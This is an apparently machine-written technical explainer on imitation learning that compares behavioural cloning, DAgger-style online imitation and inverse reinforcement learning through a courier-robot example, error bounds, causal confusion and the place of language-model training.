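# Imitation learning in the narrow and the broad sense, and the place of inverse reinforcement learning

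## What imitation learning is, and its narrow and broad senses

Imitation learning, also called "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning", is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of a person, or less often another program, doing it. It suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily program, and tasks for which nobody can write a good numerical score, such as driving or tying a knot. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, among the field's earliest successes. ALVINN's neural network had one hidden layer of five units and learned from human driving to turn camera images into steering commands.

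The system can use the examples to learn to act as the person acted, or to infer what the person was trying to achieve and then pursue that goal, perhaps through quite different actions. In the narrow sense, imitation learning means only copying the person's actions. The broad sense includes every method that learns behaviour from demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a goal first. The terms "narrow" and "broad" are not standard. Authors rarely say which sense they mean, even though a claim about the safety of "imitation learning" can be reasonable in one sense and unsupported in the other.

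### The basic terms

A courier robot has to carry parcels from a mail room to an office across a tiled floor. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses 2 carpet tiles, while a route around the carpet takes 10 steps. The person who does the job now always takes the 10-step route, and the robot has to learn from her.

A *situation* (most papers write "state") is the information the robot has when it chooses a move: which tile it stands on and what covers the tiles nearby. An *action* is one step north, south, east or west. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a and situation s. The person's habits and the robot's program both define policies. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) treat both demonstrators and imitators as policies that pick actions given past interactions with the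 environment, so a situation can include the history as well as the present tile.

A robot that follows a policy from the mail room to the office produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations it encounters and actions it takes. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of the *demonstrator*, the person or system whose behaviour the learner studies (many papers say "expert" or "teacher"). One trip by the person gives the robot ten situation-action pairs.

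Recordings can mislead a learner that senses less than the demonstrator did. Osa and colleagues describe a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot cannot detect. The robot learns the detour and makes it even where there is no obstacle. The courier robot has the same problem if its sensors do not detect carpet.

A *reward function* scores situations and actions, and *reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to maximise the total score. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point and each carpet tile subtracts a further c points. The person's route then totals −10 and the direct route −8 − 2c. If c = 3, the direct route totals −14 and going round is better, but if c = 0.5, the direct route totals −9 and a robot that maximises reward will cross the carpet.

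The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often the policy visits each pair of situation and action. On the person's route each of the ten pairs takes up a tenth of the visits and the carpet takes up none. If the robot cut across the carpet on one trip in ten, it would make 98 steps over the ten trips, 2 of them from carpet tiles, and the carpet's share would be about 2%. For tasks with no fixed end, *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023) has the usual formula, which gives later visits less weight:

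d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here t counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight falls. The measure is useful because, for a given reward function, it fully determines a policy's expected reward. Multiplying each pair's share by its reward and adding the results gives the expected reward, up to a constant factor. A learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore does as well as the demonstrator under any reward function of situations and actions, even an unknown one.

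An occupancy measure also identifies the policy that produced it. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) relies on this one-to-one correspondence. Dividing the visits to a situation-action pair by all visits to that situation gives the probability of taking that action there. This works only for situations that are visited. The person never stands on carpet, so her occupancy measure doesn't determine what she would do there.

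*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q over actions, it is the sum of p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)] over all actions a. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. At the tile where the two routes split, the person goes round with probability 1. If the robot goes round with probability 0.9, the divergence with the person's policy as p is ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats. With the robot's policy as p, the divergence is infinite because the robot sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

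So it matters whether a method puts the demonstrator or the learner first when it measures the gap between them. Ordinary supervised training on recorded actions puts the demonstrator first. Osa and colleagues show that when the demonstrator has two distinct habits and the learner's policy is too simple to represent both, this order makes the learner average them, whereas putting the learner first makes it settle on one.

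### Three questions that sort the families

Three families of method recur in the literature. *Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning of the demonstrator's actions from a fixed set of recordings. In *online imitation*, the demonstrator stays available and supplies actions for situations that arise while the learner is acting. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The methods differ in whether they learn a policy or a reward function, whether the training data come from situations the demonstrator or the learner encountered, and what, if anything, the finished system optimises in use.

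| Family | Learns | Training situations come from | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | a policy | the demonstrator | the policy gives an action directly |
| Online imitation | a policy | the learner's own attempts, with actions from the demonstrator | the policy gives an action directly |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | a reward function, then a way to obtain it | the demonstrator for the reward, and usually the learner's own trials as well | the system acts to obtain the inferred reward |

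Behavioural cloning gives the courier robot ten instructions of the form "on this tile, step east". If the instructions depend only on the tile's position, they don't take carpet into account, and the robot will drive every day over any new carpet someone lays across the longer route.

In online imitation, the training data includes trips the robot makes itself. If a wheel slips and the robot ends up on a carpet tile where the person never stood, she supplies the step she would take from there. The data then covers the robot's mistakes as well as her own successful trips. The robot still learns only what she would do, not why she would do it.

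IRL looks for reward functions under which the person's choice makes sense. If she was picking the best route, and if only steps and carpet mattered to her, then a carpet tile is at least as bad for her as one extra step. The robot then works out its own best route under such a reward, and can change that route if the carpet moves. Both assumptions are strong. For example, she may have gone the long way to pass the coffee machine. Even if both hold, the demonstration does not show how much worse a carpet tile is than a step.

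The table's last column simplifies what happens in practice. The publisher's abstract of Osa and colleagues' survey describes IRL's behaviour as the result of an optimisation problem that the system solves afresh for each new case. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) instead describe using RL to train a policy on the inferred reward. That policy can then run without further optimisation, though the inferred reward has shaped what it does. Training a policy by cloning also does not guarantee that the network performs no internal search for goals, and safety researchers disagree about this possibility.

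Projects with real robots divide along the same lines, as in two that Osa and colleagues compare. Abbeel and colleagues used a supervised method to learn the flight paths of an acrobatic model helicopter from an expert's demonstrations. Zucker and colleagues used demonstrations to recover a reward function for the footsteps of a four-legged robot. Because that reward depended on features of the terrain, the robot could apply its footstep planning to different ground.

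They advise choosing the most compact description of the behaviour. Ten instructions are enough for one corridor, but for a courier who works in a hundred buildings, a rule about carpet is far shorter than a hundred lists of turns. However, the same survey mentions that the reward function can itself be hard to learn for complicated handling tasks such as knot-tying.

### How authors draw the line

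Surveys of the field mostly use the broad sense. Osa and colleagues call behavioural cloning and IRL the "two major classes" of imitation learning, and Zare and colleagues adopt the same pair. Both surveys treat online imitation as part of behavioural cloning rather than as a separate class, with DAgger ("dataset aggregation", a method in which the expert labels situations that the learner has reached) as the standard example. This grouping is reasonable because cloning and online imitation both produce a policy that copies actions, but it hides a difference in who has to be present and who is in control during training.

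In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use three categories that differ from the three families above. Explicit imitation uses records of both situations and actions. Implicit imitation uses records of situations only, such as video of someone at work with no log of the controls. The third category is IRL, which aims to learn "why" the expert behaves in a certain way, while the other two address "how". They count all three as imitation learning. They also use "online" differently, to describe a learner that interacts with its environment during training, whether or not a teacher is available.

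*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of learning from demonstrations that don't record the expert's actions, warns that matching how often the expert visits each situation does not in general ensure similar behaviour. For example, two guards who walk the same loop in opposite directions visit every tile equally often. Methods can avoid this problem by matching the transitions from one situation to the next.

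The surveys also classify particular methods differently. Adversarial imitation trains a policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Zare and colleagues present it as an extension of IRL, while Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify it as explicit imitation. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat IRL as separate from imitation learning rather than part of it, though both aim to match the distribution of the expert's behaviour.

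Writers on AI safety tend to use the term more narrowly. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend their title's claim for "a sufficiently advanced supervised learning algorithm, trained to imitate humans". Several of the opposing arguments they reconstruct start from the premise that learned imitation is the prediction of what a human would do. Their case covers systems that copy human actions, but not a robot that maximises a reward inferred from human actions, which would also count as an imitation learner in most surveys.

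Writers disagree even about whether predicting humans counts as imitating them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) separates the two, on the grounds that a predictive model might describe people unlike any it has seen if the conditions it receives imply that such people exist. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, applies the word "imitation" widely. An object-recognition system copies the people who labelled its pictures and a translation system copies translators, so in his view imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, under other names. All of this is still imitation in the narrow sense of copying human outputs.

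"Narrow" has a further meaning that causes confusion. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, uses "narrow value learning" for methods that produce wanted behaviour in some limited domain, without any promise about novel circumstances. The contrast is with "ambitious" value learning, which would infer the standards by which people judge good and bad and apply them everywhere. Shah's distinction concerns the range of situations covered. By it, behavioural cloning and most existing work on IRL are both narrow. (Paul Christiano had used the same phrase for learning a person's instrumental goals and values, which makes a third meaning.)

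Narrow imitation, by contrast, is defined by what the system learns, however many tasks it covers, so a system can be narrow in one sense and not the other. An IRL courier that works in a single corridor is narrow in Shah's sense but counts as imitation only in the broad sense. A network trained to continue every kind of human writing is a narrow imitator, even though it covers a very wide range of tasks.

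### Where language models fit

That last network is a language model, and the terms from the courier example apply to it almost unchanged. Sun and van der Schaar treat the text so far as the situation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the model as the policy. The environment only appends the token. Given "The color of the sky", the model picks "is", which creates a new situation, and there it picks "blue". The set-up has no reward function, because the text doesn't include a score for a good continuation.

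Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, raises the probability of whatever token came next in a huge body of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning follows, on a smaller and better set of examples. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that the training is the same in both stages. For example, after "The quick brown fox", the model is trained to give a higher probability to "jumps", out of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models after pretraining, explicitly calls fine-tuning imitation and describes how a few thousand expert examples teach a model the format and phrasing of a good answer.

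Both stages are therefore behavioural cloning. Pretraining is an odd case because the text comes from many writers rather than a single demonstrator, and most of them were not demonstrating anything to anyone. The writers also knew and saw things they did not write down, so the problem of the hidden obstacle arises on a very large scale.

The demonstrator may also be another model, and training on text it wrote is ordinary cloning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish this from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to all the options. At a crossroads, for example, the imitator receives "turn right", while the distilled student receives something like "80% right, 20% left".

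Learning from ratings is fundamentally different from learning from demonstrations, because raters judge behaviour without demonstrating it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and RL trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Sun and van der Schaar list preferences as the data for RLHF, whereas imitation and IRL both need a record of behaviour. They still discuss RLHF as part of IRL because both do learn a reward from human data.

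Learning from ratings falls outside imitation even in the broad sense, because it can produce behavior that no one has demonstrated. Suppose a manager who has never carried a parcel watches the courier robot try two routes and points to the better one. The robot may end up on a path that no person has ever walked. *What Broke & Why* makes the same division from the engineer's side: imitation can teach whatever someone can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge.

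A finished chatbot usually combines imitation learning with reinforcement learning (RL). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models of the time as RL agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive "base policy". The base policy is the imitator, and any safety it has as an imitator may not carry over to the agent that RL produces from it.

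### Four questions about safety

A system trained on demonstrations may face situations they never covered. Zare and colleagues describe the trouble with cloning as a mismatch between the situations the expert reached, which the learner trains on, and the situations the learner reaches when it acts. This is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. In driving, it can end in a crash, because the cloned policy may not have learned how to get back to the road covered in the demonstrations. A demonstrator on call can fill such gaps if someone notices them. An inferred reward function does assign a reward to an unfamiliar tile, but that reward may be wrong.

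The methods carry different risks during training. Cloning can learn entirely from recordings, without running the robot. Online imitation often puts a partly trained learner in control, with a person watching and perhaps ready to take over. IRL commonly needs repeated trials in the environment, which Zare and colleagues warn can be inherently unsafe for applications such as cars and aircraft.

Once in use, a successful clone does what the demonstrator would probably have done, bad habits included, whereas a system built by IRL acts to get a high score. If the score leaves out something the person cared about but never happened to reveal, such as keeping fire exits clear, the courier robot loses no points for blocking one.

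Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, while an agent trained on a recovered reward function may do so. Greater capability should bring a good imitator closer to the person it copies, whereas it helps an agent that maximises an inferred reward find better ways to increase that reward. Any error in the inferred reward then matters more.

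## Behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as predicting what the demonstrator did in a given situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964, more than twenty years before ALVINN. Engineers still use it widely for robots and, usually under other names, for language models.

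### The case for cloning

The main attraction of behavioural cloning is that nobody has to write down a reward. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes the usual alternative in robotics, where engineers hand-design the cost functions a planner uses to rate how bad each option is. This work is slow and difficult. A courier robot trained by cloning needs no figure for how bad a carpet tile is, so nobody can get that figure wrong. The robot also can't raise its training score by exploiting a loophole, because the score improves only when the robot matches the recorded steps more closely.

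Cloning needs no exploration either. A system that learns by trial and error has to take some bad actions to find out that they are bad, whereas a driving system trained by cloning learns from recordings of someone who mostly stayed on the road. The recordings may come from work people were doing anyway, and engineers can remove bad examples before training.

Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning, and engineers use the same software and checks as they would for an image classifier. They hold back some of the recordings, test the predictions on them, and stop training when the error stops falling. They need no simulator, and no teacher has to be available during training. Even de Haan and colleagues, whose paper is about a serious flaw in the method, accept that with careful engineering it has produced good results on several practical problems.

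### The log-loss objective

Suppose the recordings contain N pairs of a situation sᵢ and an action aᵢ. Cloning usually chooses the policy π that makes the *log loss* as small as possible:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss on a state-action pair is 0 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 1, about 0.105 if the probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

With enough recordings, this average approaches its expected value under the demonstrator's policy π*. For each pair, −ln π(a | s) equals −ln π*(a | s) plus ln[π*(a | s)/π(a | s)]. Averaging the two parts over the demonstrator's behaviour gives

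L(π) = E[H(π*(· | s))] + E[KL(π*(· | s) ‖ π(· | s))]

Here H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the demonstrator is in a situation, and E averages over the situations she visits. The entropy term doesn't depend on the learner, so reducing the log loss reduces the KL divergence from the demonstrator by the same amount. If the network can represent her policy, the loss is lowest when π = π* in every situation she visits.

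The same holds for a language model's next token. Suppose that after some phrase 70% of writers put "long" and 30% put "short". A model that gives each word probability 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 nats. Matching the writers' proportions lowers the loss to 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of the writers' choices and the lowest loss any model can reach. The difference of 0.082 nats is the first model's KL divergence from the writers' distribution. Minimising log loss therefore trains a model to reproduce the proportions in the text, not just the most common word, and the loss stays above zero however good the model becomes.

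When actions are quantities such as steering angles, engineers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. This is equivalent to minimising log loss for a policy whose actions follow a bell curve of fixed width centred on the prediction.

### How small errors add up

When a driving program trained by behavioural cloning steers slightly wrong, it reaches situations missing from its training recordings, where it is more likely to steer wrong again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, because such errors compound, the upper bound on how much worse the learner can perform than the demonstrator grows with the square of the task's length.

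Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and write J for a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the average probability, per step, that the learner chooses a different action from the demonstrator in situations taken from the demonstrator's own trips. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

The bound follows from comparing the robot and the person on a trip with the same start, where every chance event turns out the same way for both. Until they first disagree, they are in the same situation, and it is one that the person's own trips produce. The chance that they first disagree at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the learner's error rate at that step. After that, the recordings give no guarantee about the robot's behaviour, so in the worst case it incurs an extra cost of 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The total extra cost is at most Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1), which is no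 more than T Σₜ εₜ = εT². The bound grows with T² because a longer trip gives the robot more steps at which to make a first mistake and more steps over which that mistake can add cost.

If ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the learner is right 99.9% of the time, and under the assumptions of ordinary supervised learning we would expect about one mistake in the whole task. The bound on the extra cost is 1,000, which is vacuous because no policy can cost more than that. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the sum before the last simplification gives a bound of about 500.

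It is also possible to work out what happens to a learner that never recovers from its first error. It has a 37% chance of finishing without one, and the expected number of steps it spends off course is

T − Σₜ (1 − ε)ᵗ ≈ 368

with t running from 1 to T. On a task of 100 steps, the same learner would spend only about 5 steps off course. Cloning is much easier to defend for short tasks.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so that term is not just the result of a loose proof. One of them, from Kääriäinen (2006), concerns a program that predicts the next item in a sequence. It trains with the correct previous item as input but has to run on its own previous output, as a language model does when it writes. The expected number of mistakes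 is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2, or about 284 for the same ε and T. The formula fits a learner that should keep repeating one of two symbols but sometimes switches by accident. A second accidental switch corrects the first, so this learner does slightly better than the learner that never recovers.

Bagnell advises treating T as how long one mistake can keep causing problems, rather than as the number of decisions. A courier robot that drifts into a wall and slides back on course has a short effective T, even on a long route.

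He also describes a failure of cloning in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove while a program recorded the screen images and steering angles, and a linear regression learned to predict the angles from the images. The cloned driver failed three or four times a lap. The regression was capable enough for the task, and its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so overfitting was not the cause. Having the person label the learner's own driving fixed the problem, while adding more recordings did not. ALVINN's designer, Dean Pomerleau, added synthetic training examples and used online learning to deal with this difficulty, so ALVINN was not a plain clone.

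### When the length of the task stops mattering

For discrete actions, such as moves on a grid or tokens, Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, the error of a clone trained with log loss need not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain that this result uses error measured over whole trajectories, while the older bound starts from an error per step.

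The difference is easiest to see when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If q is the chance that the clone departs from her actions anywhere on a trip, and R is the largest total penalty for a trip, then the clone's extra penalty is at most qR. Log loss controls q directly, because the clone repeats a recorded trip exactly with probability Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ), which is e raised to minus the log loss summed over the trip. So q can't exceed the expected value of that sum.

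If the learner errs at a fixed rate ε per step and each step can cost 1, then q is at most εT, R is T, and the bound is again εT². But neither quantity has to grow with T. If all that matters is whether the parcel arrives, R is 1 however many steps the trip takes. A trip of 1,000 steps also supplies 1,000 examples. If a single rule among the learner's M candidates governs all of them, training on n complete trips reduces q to the order of ln(M)/n, which does not depend on T. For a million candidate rules and 10,000 recorded trips, that is about 0.0014 up to a constant factor, compared with the 63% chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps at a fixed error rate of 0.001 per step.

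The old bound remains true, but it takes ε as given, and ε may shrink as trips get longer. The newer analysis assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's own rule. Bagnell had called this kind of assumption "generally far too strict", and his racing game may be a case where it fails. A linear function of the screen image probably can't reproduce a human driver exactly, which would explain why extra recordings helped so little. Large neural networks come closer to meeting the assumption, but no network can meet it when the demonstrator reacted to something the recordings leave out.

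Text seldom has one right continuation, so an error bound for language models must allow for demonstrators who act at random. The KL divergence between the writers' distribution over whole texts and the model's is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An average of 0.001 nats per token therefore adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the writers' and the model's probabilities of any event, such as the text containing an insult, can then differ by at most 0.71. The true gap may be far smaller, but this bound is too weak to be much use for long texts.

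### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The argument for discrete actions assumes that the clone has a good chance of matching the demonstrator's action exactly. With continuous actions, it has almost none. If the driver chose a steering angle of 3 degrees, for example, 3.001 degrees counts as a miss. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that sees n exact samples of an unknown function with limited slope. Its average error can fall to about 1/n, yet in the worst case its probability of hitting the right value exactly is zero. The error rate ε is then 1 however close the clone's actions are to the demonstrator's, and the bounds for discrete actions give no useful guarantee.

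Their main theorem shows that the problem is not just a result of how errors are counted. It concerns machines in which disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the controls are left alone and when the expert operates them. The expert is deterministic, so chance plays no part in its actions, and smooth, so small changes in the situation produce small changes in the action. In some of these tasks, a learner can predict the expert's actions on the expert's own trips with a small error δ, but any smooth, deterministic policy it learns has an execution error at least proportional to 1.05ᵀδ, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The theorem covers every way of learning from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further trials. If the machine may be unstable when its controls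 are left alone, the factor rises to 2ᵀ, and with enough dimensions the bound applies to every type of policy.

The trouble arises because the learner doesn't know how the machine responds to its controls. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a machine whose only variable, x, is its deviation from the right course. Each step changes x to ρx + u in one version of the machine and to −ρx + u in the other, where u is the control and ρ is greater than 1. The learner knows ρ but not which version it has. Near the right course, a smooth policy behaves roughly like u = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + ρ or by k − ρ. No value of k makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. If ρ = 1.1, setting k = −1.1 removes the deviation in the first version but multiplies it by −2.2 in the second. The learner can't tell the versions apart from recordings of an expert who never deviates.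 Both versions are unstable when left alone, but the full proof builds on a pair of two-dimensional machines that aren't.

In simulations of a machine built for the main theorem, the plain clone's performance got worse during training while its error on held-out recordings fell. Random control signals did better than any of the learned policies, because the machine settles by itself. More complicated policies did better than the plain clone. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by refining random noise in steps, reduced the error. *Action chunking*, which predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the situation in between, avoided the exponential growth. The main theorem does not rule out either method, because neither maps the present situation smoothly to an action with the same noise everywhere.

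Better recordings can also help. If the expert's trips cover enough of the surrounding situations, the error bound for plain cloning with a smooth policy grows only linearly with T. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the exponential lower bound and studies both remedies.

The exponential result does not apply to text, because language models choose from a finite list of tokens. Robot builders can't avoid it simply by dividing each motor command into discrete levels, since the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. However, these are worst-case theorems about specially constructed machines. They show that low prediction error can't guarantee good control, but they don't show how often ordinary robots behave this badly.

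### Causal confusion

A clone can predict the right action from the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues imagine two networks trained to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. The light predicted braking almost perfectly in the recordings because it came on when the human driver had just braked. When the clone drives, the light comes on only if the clone itself brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

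This is *causal confusion*, in which the learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. It is a form of distribution shift, and extra information can make it worse. To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they drew a small symbol for it on the screen. The networks learned to predict held-out recordings almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the symbol lowered both the prediction error and the score.

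They also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving networks in the game GTA V. The network that was given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when driving, it averaged 6.49 collisions to the other's 3.38 and covered little more than half the distance.

Past actions are good predictors of the next action because people seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next. If a driver changes pedal or steering once in 50 frames, a network that repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time without using any information about the road. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem" and offers a remedy that uses only recordings, which is possible because the designers already know which clue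 is misleading.

When designers don't know which inputs the expert's actions depend on, they generally need more than the recordings. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by running the candidate policies and observing their reward. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, don't need to question the expert or observe a reward, but they must be able to set the system's starting state. They applied their method to two simple simulated tasks.

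A language model that works through a long task reads a growing record of its own past actions, so it could make copycat errors too. Experiments on small games and driving simulators can't show how common such errors are in much larger models trained on more varied data.

### How cloning answers the four safety questions

The training objective does not constrain what a clone does in situations the demonstrator never visits, because log loss weights each situation by how often she visits it. Two courier robots could match her recorded trips equally well, yet one might stop at a fire door that appears in none of them while the other drives into it. The network's design and the details of training determine which robot the engineers get. More varied recordings reduce the number of unfamiliar situations, but further training can also disrupt behaviour elsewhere. For example, fine-tuning a language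 model on a narrow set of harmful examples may change its behaviour in very different situations.

Cloning can train without running the robot, but it is hard to judge afterwards whether the clone is ready. In the kart game, in Pong and in the simulated control system, error on held-out recordings was a poor guide to performance. Engineers have to run the clone to find out how it behaves, so the first trials carry some of the danger that cloning avoids in training, and they need the same precautions as tests of any other untried machine.

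A clone's clearest advantage in use is that it has no specified goal, so it has no score to raise by blocking a fire exit. It will still copy a demonstrator who blocks one.

A more capable clone should be more faithful, but only in the kinds of situation that the recordings cover. A stronger network may fit the recordings better by using a clue like the brake light, and it would then drive worse despite its lower loss. If a clone will work in places its demonstrators never went, recording a wider range of situations will probably help more than lowering the loss on the existing recordings.

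## Online imitation, where the teacher corrects the learner's own situations

A clone most needs examples of how to act in the situations its own mistakes create, but a competent demonstrator rarely gets into those situations. Online imitation collects these examples by letting the learner act and having the demonstrator supply the right actions for the situations the learner reaches.

Online imitation is still narrow imitation, because the target is still the demonstrator's action in each situation. Let ℓ(s, π) measure how far policy π departs from her action in situation s. Cloning minimises the average of ℓ over situations from her trips, while online imitation minimises it over situations from the learner's own trips. The second average is harder to minimise because changing the policy also changes the situations the learner reaches. Engineers therefore can't gather the right data in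 advance, so they alternate between running the learner and retraining it.

### DAgger and its error bound

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, works in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on her recorded actions, as in cloning.
2. That policy controls the robot for one or more trips. For every situation it reaches, the demonstrator gives the action she would have taken there.
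3. Engineers add these new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

DAgger keeps the old data because a policy trained only on the latest round might repeat mistakes that an earlier round had corrected. Keeping it also makes DAgger a *no-regret* method, which means that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Because DAgger measures each policy's loss in the situations that policy reaches, a low average over the rounds means that at least one policy imitates the teacher well there.

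The error bound depends on how costly a mistake is to repair. Let ε be the learner's average chance per step of departing from the demonstrator, now measured in situations the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof compares trips on which the learner controls the first t steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the expected cost only if the learner departs from the demonstrator's action at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up the T steps gives the bound uTε.

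With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 5, DAgger's extra cost is at most 5, whereas the cloning bound εT² is 1,000. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its ε covers a wider range of situations and may be harder to keep low. The full theorem adds a constant to the bound and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, possibly thousands here.

Whether the bound improves on εT² depends on u. If the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps of a mistake, u stays small however long the trip is. If the robot's first mistake sends it down a staircase, u may be close to T, which makes the bound close to εT² again. Online imitation teaches a learner to recover from mistakes, so it can't help much when recovery is impossible.

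In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds than the theorem suggests. In the kart game where the plain clone had failed, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images at five per second. After 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of driving, the kart no longer fell off the track. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that ends with a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

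Ross and colleagues also trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. The demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped from well before an obstacle, so a clone's training data contained no examples of getting away once pressed against one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then supplied the right button presses for those situations. Mario spent so long stuck in the first rounds that much of the data was repetitive. When the planner controlled a share of the moves that halved each round, the average distance rose from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long.

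### Letting the human take over, or the learner ask

The corrections DAgger needs are unnatural for people to give. The kart's human expert had to give steering angles while the program's steering moved the kart, like turning a wheel that isn't connected to the car. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that people find it hard to judge the right action in a strange situation when they can't see the effect of their corrections.

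One solution is HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), in which a person watches the robot, takes control when she thinks it needs help, and hands control back afterwards. Her corrections become training data. She sees the results of her actions and can prevent some accidents, but she has to watch constantly, which is impractical for someone supervising several robots.

In other variants, the learner determines when the supervisor takes over. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the robot's action will differ from the supervisor's, and hands control to the supervisor when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and hands over control when they disagree. LazyDAgger hands over control at the same threshold as SafeDAgger but keeps the supervisor in control until the predicted difference drops below a second, lower threshold, so the supervisor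 makes more corrections in fewer sessions.

Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of times she has to step in per trip, L is the time lost in switching control to her and back, and I is the number of actions she takes each time. Suppose switching costs 10 steps. Four interventions of 5 actions cost 4 × 15 = 60 steps, while one intervention of 20 actions costs 30, although she performs 20 actions in both cases.

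ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation is either novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several policies, trained on different samples of the supervisor's data, disagree about the action. It measures risk by estimating the robot's chance of reaching its goal from its current situation. Novelty and risk don't always coincide. When a robot feeds someone, its policies may agree closely about the last few centimetres before the mouth, even though there is almost no room for error there, while disagreement about how to move the arm through empty space may not matter. The supervisor states how often she is willing to help, and the program sets a threshold for each measure from the situations the robot has already visited. If she chooses 1%, each threshold is set so that it would have triggered a request in 1% of those situations.

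In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. With ThriftyDAgger, the people did 58% better at their own task and the robots did 80% better at theirs than with the next best method. The study was small and put no physical robots at risk, but it suggests that the timing of requests for help makes a large difference to how much one person can supervise.

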